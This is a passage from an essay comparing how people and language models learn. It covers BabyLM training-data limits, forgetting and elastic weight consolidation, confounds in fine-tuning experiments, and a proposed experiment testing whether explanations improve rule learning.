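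The competitions limit the training text because children learn language from relatively few words. Warstadt and colleagues cite an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, and fewer than 100 million by age 13. Language models typically train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as much. A child hearing 7 million words a year would need about 140,000 years to hear a trillion.

A BabyLM model can read many more words than its training collection contains, because it can go through the same text repeatedly. The model that won both main tracks of the first competition made over 450 passes through the larger collection and over 2,000 through the smaller one, or roughly 45 billion and 20 billion words. The third and fourth competitions allowed at most ten passes. The organisers have defended repetition by arguing that people also revisit their memories, but Bazin and colleagues object that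 the organisers don't justify treating the two as alike. The text also differs from what children hear. Only about 5% of the first collection came from recordings of speech to children, and none of it came with the gestures and objects that help a child work out what somebody means.

Similar differences affect research on rules of conduct. The documents in *Model Spec Midtraining* were all about one model spec and contained 41 million tokens, or perhaps 30 million words. A child would take four to fifteen years to hear that many words on all subjects combined.

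### Forgetting and consolidation

People forget over time, but the brain also stabilises some memories in a process called consolidation. In an influential 1995 theory, James McClelland and colleagues proposed that one part of the brain stores new experiences quickly and then replays them to another part. The second part learns slowly and mixes the new material with the old, which protects both.

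A stored model has neither process, so leaving a week between two lessons could help only if other training happened in between. A model also replays old lessons only if its trainer puts them back into the data. Russin and colleagues' networks forgot one category while learning the next, and TELLME's retention test measured milder forgetting of the same kind.

*Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models* describes an attempt to give models something like consolidation. People who stop hearing their first language after early childhood typically keep most of it, but they find a second language harder to learn than a young child would. The researchers reproduced both effects by making important weights harder to change. Their method, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the loss on new material:

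$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^{*})^2$$

Each $\theta_i$ is one of the model's weights, and $\theta_i^{*}$ is its value at the end of the earlier training. $F_i$ estimates how much the earlier learning depends on that weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages changes to important weights and leaves any weight with an $F_i$ of zero free to change. Better retention therefore meant less new learning, as it seems to in people. A developer who wants a rule to survive later training may face the same tradeoff.

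### Effort and motivation

Some methods help people partly by getting them to concentrate. A quiz can stop a student's mind from wandering, and a prompt to explain can stop a reader from skimming. This part of the benefit should not carry over to fine-tuning, because the training program computes the loss the same way on the last page of a lesson as on the first.

Boredom also shouldn't limit how much a model can practice, whereas no child would sit through 2,000 repetitions. The BabyLM results fit this prediction, since more passes through the same text were among the changes that consistently helped. So where people do worse with more repetition, a model could do better, at least until it starts to overfit.

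It is difficult to predict the results of reinforcement learning from findings about incentives, because a reward in training works differently from a motive. A clerk who expects a bonus can decide to check the next order more carefully without first learning anything new. In reinforcement learning, the training program calculates a reward only after the model has made an attempt, and then changes the weights.

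### Awareness of what one does not know

People often misjudge their own learning, as the overconfident rereaders in Roediger and Karpicke's study did. A test can correct this by showing students what to study next. In ordinary fine-tuning, the trainer chooses the material, so the model's estimate of its knowledge matters only if the trainer uses it.

Models do have some information about what they know. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that large models could often estimate whether they would answer a question correctly, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of questions. Acting on this information is harder. Han and colleagues cite findings that models asked to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback often fail to improve it and can make it worse.

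Models should therefore benefit from noticing gaps, as people do, mainly when something outside the model finds the gaps. A training program can do this by measuring the model's errors directly. The more successful BabyLM curricula did something similar by choosing material according to its effect on the model.

### What makes the experiments hard to compare

To interpret an experiment, we need to know more than which human limits the model shares, because the conditions often differ in other ways besides the teaching method. The table gives examples from studies of worked solutions, critiques, rewards and rules of conduct.

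| Problem | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal amounts of text | Xu's model wrote shorter responses when it could see a worked solution, and extra passes closed part of the gap. | Match the tokens that bear loss and the number of updates. |
| Text from a stronger model | GPT-4o wrote the critiques for *Critique Fine-Tuning*, so they could include its own knowledge. | Use the same writer and the same information in every condition. |
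| Knowledge from pretraining | Random rewards raised a Qwen model's mathematics score by 21.4 points. | Invent the rules and test the model before training. |
| Few training runs | Khursheed and colleagues trained each constitution once. | Repeat every condition with several random seeds. |
| Tests close to the training data | Xu's two conditions tied when questions used a rule once, but not when they used it twice. | Include questions that need a new use of the rule. |

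Matching the amount of text is difficult because an explanation makes a lesson longer. If both conditions have the same number of lessons, the explained condition has more tokens. If the experimenter removes some lessons to compensate, that condition covers fewer cases. Psychologists face the same choice when they decide whether to equalise study time. Minutes can't be converted into tokens, so an experimenter has to do the matching separately for people and models.

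Pretraining can affect how quickly a model learns as well as what it knows. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers to memorise a large set of random binary sequences. The models then memorised new sequences more quickly, although the old sequences contained no information about the new ones. Even a single-layer transformer could learn a 100-bit sequence from a few presentations. A model may therefore learn an invented rule quickly because of earlier practice at memorising, and two models that both score zero before training on the rule may still learn it at different speeds.

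Comparing only a few runs can give the wrong result. Thamma and Heilbron found an improvement in text prediction about as large as the ordinary variation between runs. If a real effect equals one standard deviation of that variation, and the variation is normally distributed, comparing one run with one run will get the direction of the effect wrong about 24% of the time. With ten runs in each condition, this falls to about 1%. They used ten, and paired them so that a model with fading memory and one without began with the same weights and read the data in the same order. This pairing removes much of the remaining noise.

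### A fair experiment on explanations

An experiment could test whether explanations add anything to worked examples by having people and models study the same material. The experimenter would invent 40 rules, each with a threshold and an exception, as in the delivery rule, and would choose the numbers and exceptions at random so that knowledge of real shops doesn't help. Each person and each training run would learn four of the rules from eight solved cases per rule. Before learning, they would all try some cases without instruction, to check that they can't guess the answers. The models would also try some with the rule in their input, to check that they can apply it.

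Every learner sees the same worked solutions. The four groups differ only in a passage of fixed length that follows each answer.

| Group | Passage after the answer | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Why the deciding feature settles this case | The teaching method |
| Repetition | The same solution in other words | More text about the same case |
| Mismatch | A true explanation from one of the other 36 rules | Text with the wrong content |
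| More cases | A short extra solved case | Another use of the same space |

One person writes all the passages, using the same information for each group. The passages come after the answers so that a model can't use them for extra computation during testing. The loss is computed on the solution and the passage but not the question. All model groups train on the same number of tokens that count toward the loss and for the same number of passes, which a pilot study sets in advance. People get equal study time.

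Ten paired runs per group, on each of at least two model families, would reduce the chance that the result depends on one lucky run or one unusual model. About 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups with an effect size of 0.4. Half the people would first practise on other rules of the same type, and in half the runs the model would first be trained on such rules, to test whether explanations help beginners more than experienced learners.

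There are three kinds of test:

- **Immediate:** new cases of the practised kind, straight after learning.
- **Delayed:** more new cases after a week for people, and after further training on unrelated text for models. Every model group gets the same text, and the experimenter tests the models after several amounts of it, because no single amount is equivalent to a week.
- **Transfer:** questions that never came up in practice, both immediately and after the delay. A learner might have to say which item a customer should remove to avoid a charge, or price an order after the threshold changes.

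Taking an early test could improve a person's result on a later one, so different learners take the immediate and delayed tests. Using separate learners is easy with a trained model, because it can be copied and testing one copy doesn't change the others.

If the explanation group did better than the repetition group on delayed transfer in both people and models, the finding would carry over in the weakest sense. If prior practice also reduced the advantage in both, the finding would hold under the same conditions. The mismatch group would help identify the reason for the advantage. If mismatched explanations were useless to people but helped models as much as the right ones did, the models would be benefiting from something other than the explanations' meaning. The last group matters most to a developer, because explanations are worth writing only if they teach a model more than extra cases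 of the same length.
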